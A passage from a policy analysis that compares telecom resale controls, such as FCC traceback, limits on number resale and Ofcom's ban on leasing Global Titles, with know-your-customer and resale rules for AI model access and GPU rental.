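| 30 days, a limit that the FCC is considering | $13,000 |
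| 72 hours, a limit that ZipDX suggested | A loss of $500 |

On these invented figures, the owner would make money even if carriers cut off every new company after a month. Doubling the set-up cost to $4,000 would make little difference at 30 days, so cutting companies off quickly matters more than requiring more paperwork, unless the paperwork is very expensive. But a 72-hour limit would give an honest reseller only three days to show that a complaint was mistaken.

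Carriers may be better placed than the FCC to recognise a returning owner. Under the KYUP proposal, they would compare a new company's addresses, website and leaders with those of companies they had dealt with before. A carrier that had served three of Roy Cox's companies might recognise a fourth. If the owner moved to a different carrier, that carrier would have no earlier records to compare, unless carriers shared their files or used the same vetting service. The FCC would allow carriers to use vetting services and has asked whether to require them to do so.

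### Authorised cloud resellers

AI companies could fairly easily apply a similar duty to their authorised resellers. When a model developer sells through a cloud company and the cloud company sells through a local reseller, a contract covers each sale. The developer can vet the cloud company, the cloud company can vet the reseller, and the reseller can vet the end user. Each supplier can also close its customer's account without waiting for a regulator.

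The questions in the FCC's proposal would need little change for cloud resellers. A cloud company could ask a reseller who owns it, whom it sells to, whether another supplier has dropped it, and how it checks its customers. It could then compare the answers with the reseller's traffic. A reseller that claims to serve dentists in Ohio but sends most of its requests from servers in Singapore should have to explain why.

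Cloud companies and their resellers also earn more when customers use more, so they have the same reason as carriers not to ask who their customers are. They have no shared register, so a reseller that Microsoft dropped could apply to Amazon the next day, and Amazon might never hear of the earlier problem. Rules also vary between suppliers, which let users in China reach OpenAI's models through Azure. A one-hop duty would fix this only if the developer required its cloud partners to apply its own restrictions.

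OpenRouter would be a harder case. It accepts cryptocurrency, which the FCC regards as a warning sign. A developer applying the KYUP proposal's standard would have to decide whether OpenRouter does enough to control its users. If not, the developer would be in Carrier 2's position. Cutting off OpenRouter would stop the abusive requests but also end access for its lawful users, so the developer would probably do better to first insist on stronger checks for heavy users.

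A GPU operator could adopt the KYUP proposal's idea of talking with an owner or leader, and speak to a director of the company renting its GPUs. This would expose a hastily set up front company, though perhaps not one whose director had learned what to say.

### Relays posing as ordinary customers

The model developer in Prompt has no reason to apply a duty meant for resellers, because it doesn't know it is dealing with one. Even a dishonest voice reseller has to register with the FCC as a phone company, but a relay needs only a customer account.

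The FCC's argument from numbers therefore works against the developer. Phone companies can examine about 11,000 providers closely because they know which companies those are. To find the relays, a developer would have to examine all of its customers just as closely, including students and hobbyists, and the stranger who registered the account in Prompt might still pass.

Monitoring would help more than a stricter check at registration. The FCC's idea of checking a customer again when the traffic changes fits relays well, since an account that one programmer supposedly uses may suddenly carry the work of forty people. But the test has to be very accurate. Suppose that a developer has 10 million accounts and that relays control 24,000 of them, the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026. A test that catches 90% of relay accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others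 would give these results:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled by relays | 24,000 | 21,600 |
| Ordinary | 9,976,000 | 99,760 |

More than four in five of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary customers. The developer could reasonably ask every flagged account holder for more information, but it couldn't justify closing all the accounts.

The developer could instead ask any account above a certain level of use for the information it would require from a reseller, whether or not the customer claimed to resell. That would leave far fewer accounts to examine. A relay could stay below the limit by spreading its customers over more accounts, but this would at least raise its costs if it had to find another stranger willing to open each one.

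A relay also fails the condition that every link be honest or removable, because it can replace a closed account within hours.

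## Limits and bans on resale

Registers, traces, signatures and vetting duties are meant to make the companies in a resale chain identify one another, and they leave the chain itself in place. A regulator can also change the chain by limiting how many times companies may resell a service, excluding certain buyers, or banning resale altogether. A limit on the number of sales affects every company beyond that limit, honest or not. Excluding a buyer affects fewer companies, but sellers have to recognise the excluded buyer. A ban removes resellers, so their customers must go to the original supplier or find a substitute.

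### Why American law protects resale

American regulators spent decades stopping telephone companies from restricting resale, which the FCC is now considering doing itself. AT&T sold leased lines in bulk at a discount, but its terms of service restricted customers from reselling them. Without that restriction, a reseller could have passed part of the discount on to small businesses. In 1976 the FCC decided that restricting the resale of fixed telephone services was generally unlawful, because it discriminated unjustly between customers. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1978, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

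Congress went further in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred every local telephone company from prohibiting the resale of its telecom services or putting "unreasonable or discriminatory conditions or limitations" on it. Mobile operators have more freedom because, according to the FCC, its resale requirement for them ended in 2002.

These rules were meant to help competitors enter a market in which one company often owned the only line to a customer's building. Policymakers were suspicious of network owners that wanted to control their resellers, because an owner could use that control to keep prices up. A limit on resale can reduce competition in the same way even if it is intended to stop robocalls.

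### Allowing only one resale of a number

In March 2026 the FCC asked whether it should prohibit the resale of telephone numbers "beyond a single level". Under this limit, the provider of record could still sell numbers to a reseller, but the reseller could sell them only to its own end users. The FCC had not drafted a rule. When the Voice on the Net (VON) Coalition called the idea a proposal, the FCC replied that it was only asking for comments.

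The FCC gave two main reasons. Each extra sale can hide both the people behind a call and the company that holds their records. A reseller far removed from the provider of record may also take less care of the numbers, because fewer of the FCC's numbering rules apply to it. The FCC added that its staff find several levels of resale in most robocall investigations, but it again gave no base rate for comparison.

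The limit would shorten some investigations. The National Consumer Law Center describes investigators sending one subpoena after another along a chain of resellers, which can take weeks or months. With only one resale, they would need answers from at most two companies. If each company answers 95% of the time, investigators would reach the end user's supplier about 90% of the time, compared with 81% for a chain of four companies.

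But the reseller in the Call example bought the number from the provider of record and supplied it to the fraudster, so the number was resold only once and the chain would already comply. The limit would also depend on who counts as an end user. Geist Telecom received the Sumco Panama numbers while other companies made the calls. If Geist had presented itself to its supplier as an ordinary business customer, the sale might have looked permitted.

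The FCC asked whether providers of record could enforce the limit through their contracts, and whether it should hold both the provider and the offending reseller liable for a breach. It also asked about milder measures, such as registering each resale relationship with the FCC.

### What the industry says the limit would break

The trade group INCOMPAS (2026) gave the most detailed objections. Its first example, which has little to do with robocalls, is about traditional landlines. Some government agencies and large businesses still want them, partly because the lines supply their own power and so work during an electricity cut. An organisation with hundreds of offices may need lines from dozens of local phone companies. A reseller can buy from all of them and offer the customer a single contract, bill and repair service.

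Local phone companies buy from these resellers when a customer has offices outside their territory. If resale were limited to one level, a phone company in Ohio with a government customer in 30 states might have to make its own agreements with companies across the country. According to INCOMPAS, a government agency might have to reopen bidding if its contractor could no longer serve some sites, which can take more than a year. Landline resellers generally don't assign the numbers on the lines they sell, so the FCC could probably exempt them without losing much.

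VoIP providers are a harder case because they are the companies the FCC is worried about. A provider that gets its numbers directly must arrange connections, routing and number transfers in each area it serves. INCOMPAS says that even providers with permission to get numbers directly often do so only in busy cities and buy numbers from wholesalers elsewhere. Under the limit, such a provider could not supply those numbers to another reseller. It would have to stop selling wholesale in small markets or pay to set up there itself.

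INCOMPAS adds that this could use up numbers faster. Suppose ten VoIP providers each supply 100 numbers to resellers in the same rural area. One wholesaler could meet their combined demand from a single block of 1,000. If each provider had to take its own block, together they would hold 10,000 numbers, 9,000 of them idle.

The FCC would also have to decide what to do about numbers that companies have already resold several times. If it let current customers keep them, it would need a way to tell old resale arrangements from new ones. If it didn't let customers keep them, carriers would have to end those arrangements, and some customers would have to change suppliers.

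VON Coalition's *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2026) predict that the companies with direct access would have to sign thousands of new contracts. That estimate may be too high for VoIP alone, since about 1,700 VoIP providers report subscribers but lack permission to get numbers directly, and some of them must already buy from a provider of record. But a general limit would also affect the suppliers of many other services that use numbers, including text messaging, WhatsApp and connected devices.

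The VON Coalition also says that France and other European countries have restricted repeated resale, and that this favoured large companies without materially reducing fraud. Criminals reportedly got numbers through front companies or displayed numbers they had no right to use. This would be the most relevant evidence in the debate, but VON cites no study or figures. ATIS, the industry standards body, cites VON for the same claim, so its filing adds no independent support.

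According to ATIS, opponents of the limit include Lumen, Telnyx, Twilio and Bandwidth. Telnyx warned that the limit would concentrate the market and hurt small and mid-sized providers. Lumen, Telnyx and Bandwidth all supply numbers for resale, so they might have gained customers if small resellers had to buy from a company nearer the source. They may also have much to lose, because some of their current customers are resellers that supply other resellers.

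INCOMPAS would prefer to make every reseller certify that it won't knowingly help illegal callers. It argues that resellers that signed would be no more tolerant of robocalls than other phone companies. There is reason to doubt this, because all eight companies that the FCC removed from its register in November 2026 for ignoring trace requests had promised in their entries to answer them.

The VON Coalition suggests that each reseller keep a list of the resellers it supplies and give it to the FCC on request. This would cost much less than rebuilding the market. Investigators could use the lists to map a chain of companies if those companies kept them honestly, but could not find out which reseller had a particular number on the day of a call unless the lists also recorded the numbers.

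### Whether the FCC has the power

Opponents also argue that the limit would be illegal. The FCC relies on a section of the TRACED Act, the 2019 robocall law, in which Congress told it to examine its policies on access to numbers and change them if that could keep numbers from illegal callers. The FCC reads this as broad authority, while INCOMPAS reads it as an instruction to hold a proceeding using powers the FCC already had. The section lists registration and customer identification as possible measures but doesn't mention resale, and INCOMPAS argues that Congress would have said so if it meant to override the 1996 duty.

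The FCC could answer that it would be limiting the resale of numbers, while the 1996 Act protects the resale of telecom services. It has long maintained that numbers are a public resource and don't belong to the companies that hold them. But few customers want a phone service without a number, so a court might find the distinction artificial. The Act also forbids only "unreasonable" conditions on resale, and the FCC asked whether a limit that served the TRACED Act's purpose would be reasonable by definition.

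The duty to allow resale may not cover VoIP, because the FCC hasn't classified VoIP as a telecom service. INCOMPAS argues that the lack of such a duty doesn't give the FCC power to restrict resale. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

The VON Coalition also cites a part of the 1996 Act that required established local companies to sell their services to resellers at wholesale rates. The FCC notes that it stopped enforcing this requirement through orders in 2019 and 2020. That weakens this part of the industry's legal argument, but the general duty not to prohibit resale still applies.

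### Consumer groups also oppose it

The National Consumer Law Center and four other consumer groups also opposed the limit in a joint filing. The groups have no resale business to protect, and elsewhere in the filing they ask for tougher rules than the FCC has suggested, including a complete ban on number cycling, in which callers use many numbers for a short time each.

They worry that the limit could make it harder for people to keep a number when they change phone companies, or for the owner of a small shop to pass on its number with the business. The FCC could write exceptions for both. Their more serious objection is that a company could remain the official holder of a number but let someone else use it through call forwarding or bridging, which connects separate calls. No record would show a second resale, and investigators might find it even harder to learn who was using the number.

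The National Consumer Law Center would put the burden on the company that supplies the end user. If that company assigned numbers without recording who received them, the law would presume that the company itself made any illegal calls from those numbers. A reseller would then have a financial reason to keep records, however many companies stood between it and the provider of record. The reseller could still record a false name, as the one in Call did.

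The FCC has not announced a decision on the single-level limit. Reports of its November 2026 vote on numbering describe restrictions on who may get numbers directly, not on how often companies may resell them.

### Excluding particular buyers

The November vote barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to numbers. The FCC had already kept all three out of much of the American phone market. In 2019 it rejected China Mobile's application to provide international service, and it later revoked the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022.

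A bar on named companies is easy to apply to direct access because a single administrator knows who is applying. A wholesaler might recognise China Telecom as a buyer but not realise that a small reseller is acting for it. The single-level limit would have made it riskier to evade the bar by buying through a reseller, because the reseller could no longer claim that its customer was just another phone company.

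The FCC also restricts leases of capacity on submarine cables, which carry nearly all internet and phone traffic between continents. Cable owners lease part of this capacity to other companies, sometimes for decades. Under rules the FCC adopted in August 2025, the owner of a cable that lands in the United States may not sign or extend a lease that would let a company controlled by a "foreign adversary" install, own or manage the cable's terminal equipment. Foreign adversaries include the governments of China and Russia. The terminal equipment sits at the ends of the cable and turns data into pulses of light and back.

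Leased capacity is the closest match in telecoms to rented GPUs. The customer pays for an amount of capacity over a period of time, and nothing in the product identifies the people who use it, such as a caller's number, an attestation field or a record of each call. Like a GPU operator, the cable owner can measure how much capacity a customer uses but often can't tell what it is used for. Both have to identify the user through contracts, ownership records and control of the equipment.

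Both also have time to examine a customer before signing. Terminal equipment is in a building that the cable owner can usually inspect, and fewer than a hundred licensed cable systems land in the United States, compared with thousands of voice providers. So it should be fairly easy to find out who manages a terminal, though a front company could still sign the lease.

The cable and GPU rules have different purposes, however. The cable rule is mostly meant to protect the cable and other people's traffic from a hostile tenant, so it matters who runs the equipment. A Chinese company that only sends data through capacity someone else manages is much less of a threat. The November 2026 GPU rule is meant to keep computing power from the tenant. A Chinese company can still train its model even if the GPU operator runs all the software and never lets the company's engineers touch a machine. A GPU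 rule therefore has to cover managed services that the cable rule can safely allow.

### Britain's ban on leasing Global Titles

Ofcom went furthest. In April 2025 it stopped British mobile operators from leasing Global Titles, their signalling addresses, to outside companies.

Messages from a leased address appear to come from the operator that owns it, so a surveillance company could ask a foreign network where one of that network's subscribers was without revealing itself. The foreign network could identify the sender only with help from the operator or the company that had carried the message. If the lessee had sub-leased the address, the operator might not know who the sender was either.

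Ofcom commissioned a study from Enea, which linked thousands of Global Titles with the +44 country code to malicious signalling between January 2020 and February 2024. Enea ranked +44 sixth in the world by threat, and no other G7 country was in the top ten. Enea sells firewalls for signalling networks, so it profits from concern about signalling attacks, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre separately told Ofcom that attackers had used these addresses to track people and intercept login codes.

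Ofcom compared Enea's examples with what operators had told it about their leases. About 40% of the addresses or groups of addresses belonged to three operators known to lease them. About 30% belonged to four operators that had said they didn't lease any, so either those operators had sent the messages themselves or somebody else was using their addresses. Another 25% came from numbers that nobody should have been using because Ofcom had taken them back, for example after an operator closed. A ban on leasing could deal directly with only part of this, so Ofcom also tightened its rules on misuse by operators and on unallocated numbers.

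### Why the code and the controls failed

The mobile industry had tried to fix the problem itself. In March 2023 the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, strongly advised its members not to lease Global Titles. Members that continued were supposed to follow a code by checking each lessee and its stated purpose, sending the lessee's messages through their own network, blocking message types the lessee didn't need, and ending the lease if the lessee had lied.

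The code was voluntary, and Ofcom found that no lessor had publicly signed it in two years. None of the lessors Ofcom questioned had fully implemented it. Lessors have little incentive to do so, because they collect the rent while the harm falls on other networks and their customers. Wholesale carriers have the same incentive problem with scam calls.

Poor compliance did not fully explain the abuse, because all four of the largest lessors were linked to malicious signalling, including the one with the most thorough checks and technical controls. A filter can block messages of a type that a lessee has no reason to send, but a company that delivers texts and a company that tracks people may both need to request a phone's location. Attackers also spread their requests over addresses in several countries, so no single operator sees the whole pattern. Model developers face the same difficulty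 with a distillation campaign spread over thousands of accounts.

### The alternatives Ofcom rejected

Several companies asked Ofcom to make the code compulsory or to issue detailed guidance under its existing rules. Ofcom decided that either option would be too hard to enforce. Victims might be anywhere in the world, and Ofcom would have to show both that a lessee had misused an address and that the operator had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under a ban, Ofcom needs to show only that the operator let an outside company use the address.

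Vodafone and Virgin Media O2 suggested a single level of leasing, with Ofcom approving each lease and keeping a register of lessees. The FCC asked about a very similar arrangement a year later. Ofcom rejected the suggestion because its evidence of misuse concerned lessees, not companies further along the chain. It also doubted that it could keep track of sub-leases, which one operator had said were impossible to detect directly.

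The usefulness of a single-level limit therefore depends on where the bad actors are in the resale chain. It may remove those who are two or three sales away from the source, but not those who can become direct customers, as some surveillance companies apparently did.

Ofcom also refused a lighter rule for small operators, since attackers could have moved to them. It allowed two exceptions. An operator may share its addresses with companies in the same corporate group, and with a supplier that uses them only to serve that operator. Ofcom turned down requests to exempt mobile virtual network operators, connected devices, bulk text messages and security testing, because it found that each had an alternative.

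One of those alternatives, Global Title modification, is close to a lease. Another company writes the signalling messages, and the operator replaces that company's address with its own before sending them on. Ofcom still permits this because the operator never hands over its own address, but warns that the method carries more risk than other substitutes. As with a lease, the receiving network sees a message from a British operator. But every message now passes through that operator, so it can't claim that it had no way to check them.

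New leases became illegal on the day of the announcement, 22 April 2025. Ofcom gave companies with existing leases until 22 April 2026 to make other arrangements, and until 22 October 2026 for two technically difficult changes, where it had no evidence of misuse. Companies that need their own addresses can apply to Ofcom for a block of mobile numbers, so the ban also leads some hidden users to deal directly with the regulator.

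The ban was practical partly because the market was small. Ofcom counted 81 leasing arrangements with outside companies, and 74 belonged to the four largest lessors. Most British virtual operators didn't use leased addresses. The American trade in telephone numbers involves well over a thousand VoIP providers, so a similar ban there would disrupt far more lawful business.

### Whether the spying stopped or moved

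There are no public figures yet on malicious signalling since the ban took full effect. A fall in attacks from +44 addresses would not alone show that the ban worked, because the same companies could have leased addresses in other countries. Enea's firewalls record the country code of each suspicious message, so comparing several countries before and after April 2026 could show whether attacks fell overall or moved to other countries' addresses.

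A move abroad would be easy. When Ofcom announced the ban, Commsrisk warned that spies would carry on unless other countries adopted similar rules, because Ofcom controls only addresses made from British numbers. Even some of those are outside its control. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man share the +44 code but have their own regulators, so Ofcom's ban doesn't apply to addresses leased from operators there. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2020 that the Israeli company Rayzone had leased addresses from two operators in these islands. Someone used them, along with addresses from other countries, to try to locate Princess Latifa of Dubai while she was fleeing her father.

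Jersey's regulator said in September 2024 that it was inclined to follow Ofcom, and Guernsey's consulted on its own ban in January 2025. Commsrisk argued that Ofcom could hardly campaign for action abroad while British operators were still leasing. The ban's influence abroad may prove to be its larger benefit, but that depends on what other regulators do.

Ofcom has not extended the ban to ordinary telephone numbers, so providers may still pass these on to resellers. It does penalise providers that do so carelessly. It fined Tismi £437,500 for leaving about 366,000 such numbers open to misuse by scammers, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom fines telecoms provider over GBP 400,000 for number misuse*. The fine is about £1.20 a number, which may not deter a provider that earns more than that from each one. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) opened investigations into Vonage Business and Voxbone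 over similar concerns.

### Contract terms against reselling AI models

Model developers can forbid resale in their contracts without involving a regulator, because no American law gives them a duty like the one in the 1996 Act. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from reselling its services without its express approval. OpenAI's business terms bar customers from reselling access to their accounts and from trading API keys.

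These terms protect prices as well as safety. A relay that splits a $200 subscription among several users does roughly what resellers wanted to do with AT&T's bulk discounts in 1976. The FCC saw AT&T's terms as a way to charge some customers more than others. An AI developer can reply that it has competitors, which AT&T mostly didn't, and that a flat subscription is affordable only because most people don't use all of it.

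The terms still allow a customer to build a model into its own product and sell that product, so resale is hard to define. A homework app that adds lessons and marks essays is clearly a product, but a website that passes each prompt to the model and returns the answer unchanged is close to resale, even if it has its own logo. The model's developer may see either one as a single account with thousands of users.

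A ban is useful even when the developer can't tell who the users are. If forty people use one personal subscription, the developer can close it for sharing alone, without proving that anyone asked for malicious software or copied the model, though it still has to be right about the sharing. Ofcom gained a similar advantage when it no longer had to prove that a lessee had misused an address.

The penalty is a greater weakness. A ban works through whoever the supplier or regulator can hold responsible, and these people have very different amounts to lose:

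| Ban | Who answers for a breach | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's ban on leasing Global Titles | The mobile operator whose number is in the address | Money, its numbers and possibly its right to operate |
| A developer's ban on resale, in Prompt | The stranger who registered the account | An account they have already sold |
| An operator's ban on further rental, in GPU | The broker | The rental, and future business with the operator |

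A British operator that breaks the rule can't replace its business overnight. The stranger in Prompt has nothing left to protect, and the relay has other accounts. Anthropic's terms have not prevented an open trade in Claude access on Taobao and GitHub, but they probably restrain companies that sign contracts under their own names and would lose a valuable service if Anthropic cut them off.

The companies most likely to obey a resale ban are the ones that would also have answered the developer's questions about their users. If the developer refuses to approve them, some of their customers may turn to relays instead. The developer would learn more by approving resellers that identify heavy users and attach a stable code to each user's requests, while keeping the ban for everyone else. Approved resellers would then have a reason to keep meeting these conditions, because they could lose their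 approval.

The GPU operator can use a ban on further rental more effectively, because it can check who logs in throughout the two months. If it banned all brokers, it would have to find every tenant itself, and some chips would stand idle between long rentals. Allowing a single broker that must name its tenant would avoid most of that work and idle time.

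## Does the telecom precedent hold for AI services?

Someone who wants know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI services could argue from the telephone record like this:

1. The intermediaries in a resale chain are known companies.
2. Neighbouring companies hold records of the same transaction, and an investigator can match them.
3. Someone notices the harm and can point to the transaction that caused it.
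4. Other companies can cut off one that refuses to cooperate.
5. The law can compel the companies to do all this.
6. When telephone companies did it, the harm fell.

The first five premises concern whether the telephone methods would work for AI services, and the sixth concerns whether they worked for telephones. A premise may hold for GPU rental but not for model access, so each needs to be tested for both.

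### The precedents that KYC proposals use

According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, KYC for computing came from policy researchers and companies such as Microsoft. The usual model is banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to identify very large customers. It suggests starting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its main owners, monitor how much computation it used, and report high-risk customers. Resale appears only in one item on a list of possible checks, which is that the provider would, where relevant, also look into anyone subletting the capacity.

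Egan and Heim also cite banking as a warning. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the main law against money laundering, and few banks complied. A $500,000 fine on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. The FCC's 24-hour rule for trace requests apparently had a similarly slow start.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers with airlines, banks and communications companies, all of which governments use to check or record what customers do. But the telecom rules it cites require companies to keep records for law enforcement and do not cover resale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls KYC for AI computing a natural extension of its success in finance. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents carry credentials, and compares the checks this would require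 to those made by banks, hotels and notaries. *IDs for AI Systems* describes tracing scam calls through telephone records, but the phone company in its example deals directly with the AI agent, not through a reseller.

No published proposal appears to use telephone resale as its precedent. This is surprising, because telephone regulators have spent years on the customer's customer, while the banking model mostly concerns an institution and its own customer.

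### 1. The intermediaries are known companies

The FCC can list about 11,000 voice providers because each has to register before others may accept its calls. AI companies that resell openly would be just as easy to list. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, names Eden AI and ShareAI as services similar to OpenRouter. A relay would not be on the list, because it poses as an ordinary customer. Some users have no intermediary to register, because they run free routing software such as LiteLLM on their own machines to spread requests over several suppliers.

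A relay can't hide completely, though, because it has to find customers. CNAS reports that the largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another relay, CloseAI, says it is the largest in Asia and has Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. A developer could buy access from such a relay, send a distinctive prompt, and search its own logs for the account that delivered it. The Industry Traceback Group does something similar with phone lines that attract unwanted calls. The developer would find accounts only one at a time, and the relay could replace each one within hours. But the developer would learn which relay was behind an account, which it can't learn from any check at registration.

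The premise mostly holds for GPU rental. Egan and Heim say customers usually negotiate large GPU orders with a sales team, partly because the chips are scarce, so the operator knows its broker. The tenant may still be a front company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that chip exporters certify on a standard form that they have verified each customer's owners, but it acknowledges that automated checks can miss people who hide behind complex corporate structures. Heim and colleagues suggest adopting banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. That would be affordable for an operator with 20 large customers but not for a developer with ten million accounts.

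### 2. Neighbouring companies hold records that match

Companies that serve AI models already keep useful records, but not always for long. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can get approval for no retention. Google documents retention periods of 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. These periods are long enough for a quick trace, but a developer may not suspect copying until months after the requests, when a rival releases a model that behaves like its own. By then the text may be gone. The developer could keep account names and request times for longer without keeping the prompts. That would be better for privacy, but matching is easiest with the prompts.

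A bigger obstacle is that adjacent companies in the resale chain are often not allowed to compare their records. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. OpenRouter holds the data that link a request to a user, which CNAS calls "bridging data", but has no duty to hand them over, whereas telephone carriers must answer a trace request. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law on disclosing customers' communications, makes it less clear what AI companies may share voluntarily.

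CNAS proposes that providers exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, as internet companies already do to identify terrorist material. If the same hash appeared at OpenAI and Amazon, both would know they were seeing parts of one campaign without sharing any prompts. The hashes would have to match near-copies of a prompt, or the sender could avoid detection by changing a word. Matching hashes would reveal a campaign but not the identity of the person behind it.

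GPU operators have more reliable records of how much compute a customer used than of who the customer is. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can fake many personal details but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing record of which machines they used and for how long. A tenant can still split its work among several operators, much as bank customers split deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Operators could compare customer lists to find shared tenants, though antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It would not catch a tenant that used a different front company with each operator.

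### 3. Someone notices the harm

The victim of a scam call knows when the phone rang and which number it showed, which is enough to start a trace.

If a rival copies a model through distillation, the victim is the developer, which can often read the requests. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during one distillation campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Distillation is more like phantom traffic than robocalls in that the injured party is a company that can investigate for itself.

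Relays make this harder by mixing a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary programmers. When a cloud company runs a developer's model, the developer may see none of the requests. As CNAS points out, a relay can't disguise the prompt itself, because the model has to read it, but a prompt meant to collect training data can look exactly like a programmer's request for help. The victims of other harms, such as phishing emails, are outsiders who can't tell which model was involved.

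A GPU operator is in a weaker position. Heim and colleagues cite software that used measurements from the machines to distinguish AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy. The researchers who tested it had mostly run those workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

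The main problem is that, under the November 2026 rule, the only relevant difference between two tenants may be that one has a Chinese parent company. Measurements of the machines can't show this, however accurate the software. Traceback is therefore a poor precedent for GPU rental, because a trace starts with a complaint and such a rental gives nobody a reason to complain. The lack of complaints also strengthens the case for checking identity before the rental, since the operator may get no later warning.

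### 4. Others can cut off a company that won't cooperate

When the FCC removes a company from its register, every other voice provider has to refuse that company's calls, but OpenAI may never learn that Anthropic has closed a customer's account. The customer may also be able to get the same model from another company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, was available from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. A developer can address this in its contracts with cloud companies, because they need its permission to sell the model. But developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model.

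Relays expect to lose accounts. CNAS found that CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. Bans raise the cost of running a relay, and a high enough cost would drive some customers away, so bans may not be futile. But relays were still offering deep discounts in May 2026, so they could evidently bear the cost.

A GPU operator can switch a tenant off at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. This is partly why Egan and Heim argued for regulating rentals instead of banning them. But a tenant who is cut off can go to another operator, perhaps in a country with no such rules, and Egan and Heim accept that a purely American scheme could drive customers abroad.

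The number of possible sellers is limited. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large training run, only a minority of which held AI chips. That estimate is old and very wide, but even its upper end is about an eighth of the number of voice providers in the FCC's register. Governments could probably keep a list of large GPU sites if they agreed on who should maintain it. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which examines US competition with China, found that China depends on foreign cloud computing and that the United States has not fully used this advantage. Cutting off that access would hurt Chinese companies less if they could get enough good chips at home.

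### 5. The law can compel the parties

The FCC can attach conditions to telephone numbers because it treats them as a public resource. Private contracts govern access to AI models, and it is less clear what a regulator can demand.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*. The episode shows that the government can make an American developer stop serving a model, at least temporarily. But the Atlantic Council objects that the country has no clear, public process for such restrictions.

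The order may also have had a weak legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that export rules control the "release" of technology, while a model's users see only its answers. Sharing the version of a program that a computer runs is not a controlled release just because an expert can sometimes work out from it how the program was written. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should be treated the same way. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology, but the order did not mention answers.

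CNAS warns of a similar gap, in which American suppliers might still be allowed to process a relay's requests even if the Commerce Department put the relay on its trade blacklist. It wants the president to issue an emergency sanctions order and Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which it reads as covering access to models as well as rented chips.

A new statute would still have limited effect on relays abroad. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its Azure cloud, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Telephone regulators have the same problem with foreign callers, so they put duties on gateway providers, which bring the calls into the country. An American model developer is in a similar position to a gateway provider, because the relay's requests have to reach its servers or those of a cloud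 partner. American law can require the developer to refuse a request, but it can't make a relay operator in Hong Kong reveal who sent it.

The premise is stronger for GPUs because export licences resemble blocks of telephone numbers. A government grants both, attaches conditions to them and can refuse further ones. The November rule can bind even a data centre in Malaysia through such licences.

### 6. The harm fell

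Robocalls rose after the US signing mandate of June 2021, reaching 5.5 billion in October 2022, and many of them now carried signatures, according to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023). *Robocalls* (2026) reports two explanations: the system can't fully authenticate calls that start abroad or cross older circuits, and robocallers have adapted to it. The October total was this high even though the FCC had acted against the car-warranty calls three months earlier and most of that huge campaign had stopped.

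Americans received just over 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). That is about 23% below October 2022, but two months are a poor basis for a trend, and the figures may not be strictly comparable. The totals also include lawful calls. *YouMail launches National Spam Reporting Center* (Daut, 2026) reports that scams and telemarketing account for nearly half, so a change in the number of appointment reminders could change the total.

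Complaints have fallen further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received about five million reports of unwanted calls in the 2021 fiscal year and about 48% fewer in 2025. The 2025 total of 2.6 million was higher than the year before, and most of the reports were about illegal robocalls, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). But the FTC notes that all major phone companies now offer call blocking or filtering to at least some customers, and people have no reason to complain about calls they never receive. Blocking these calls is a real benefit, but it doesn't require identifying the caller.

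Financial losses are even less informative about the trend. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports that Americans lost $2 billion in 2025 to scams that involved 29.6 billion calls and texts. That is about seven cents per call or text, but without a comparable figure for an earlier year, it can't show whether losses are falling. *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (WJR, 2026) reports that unwanted calls are declining but that scammers still find ways to make money.

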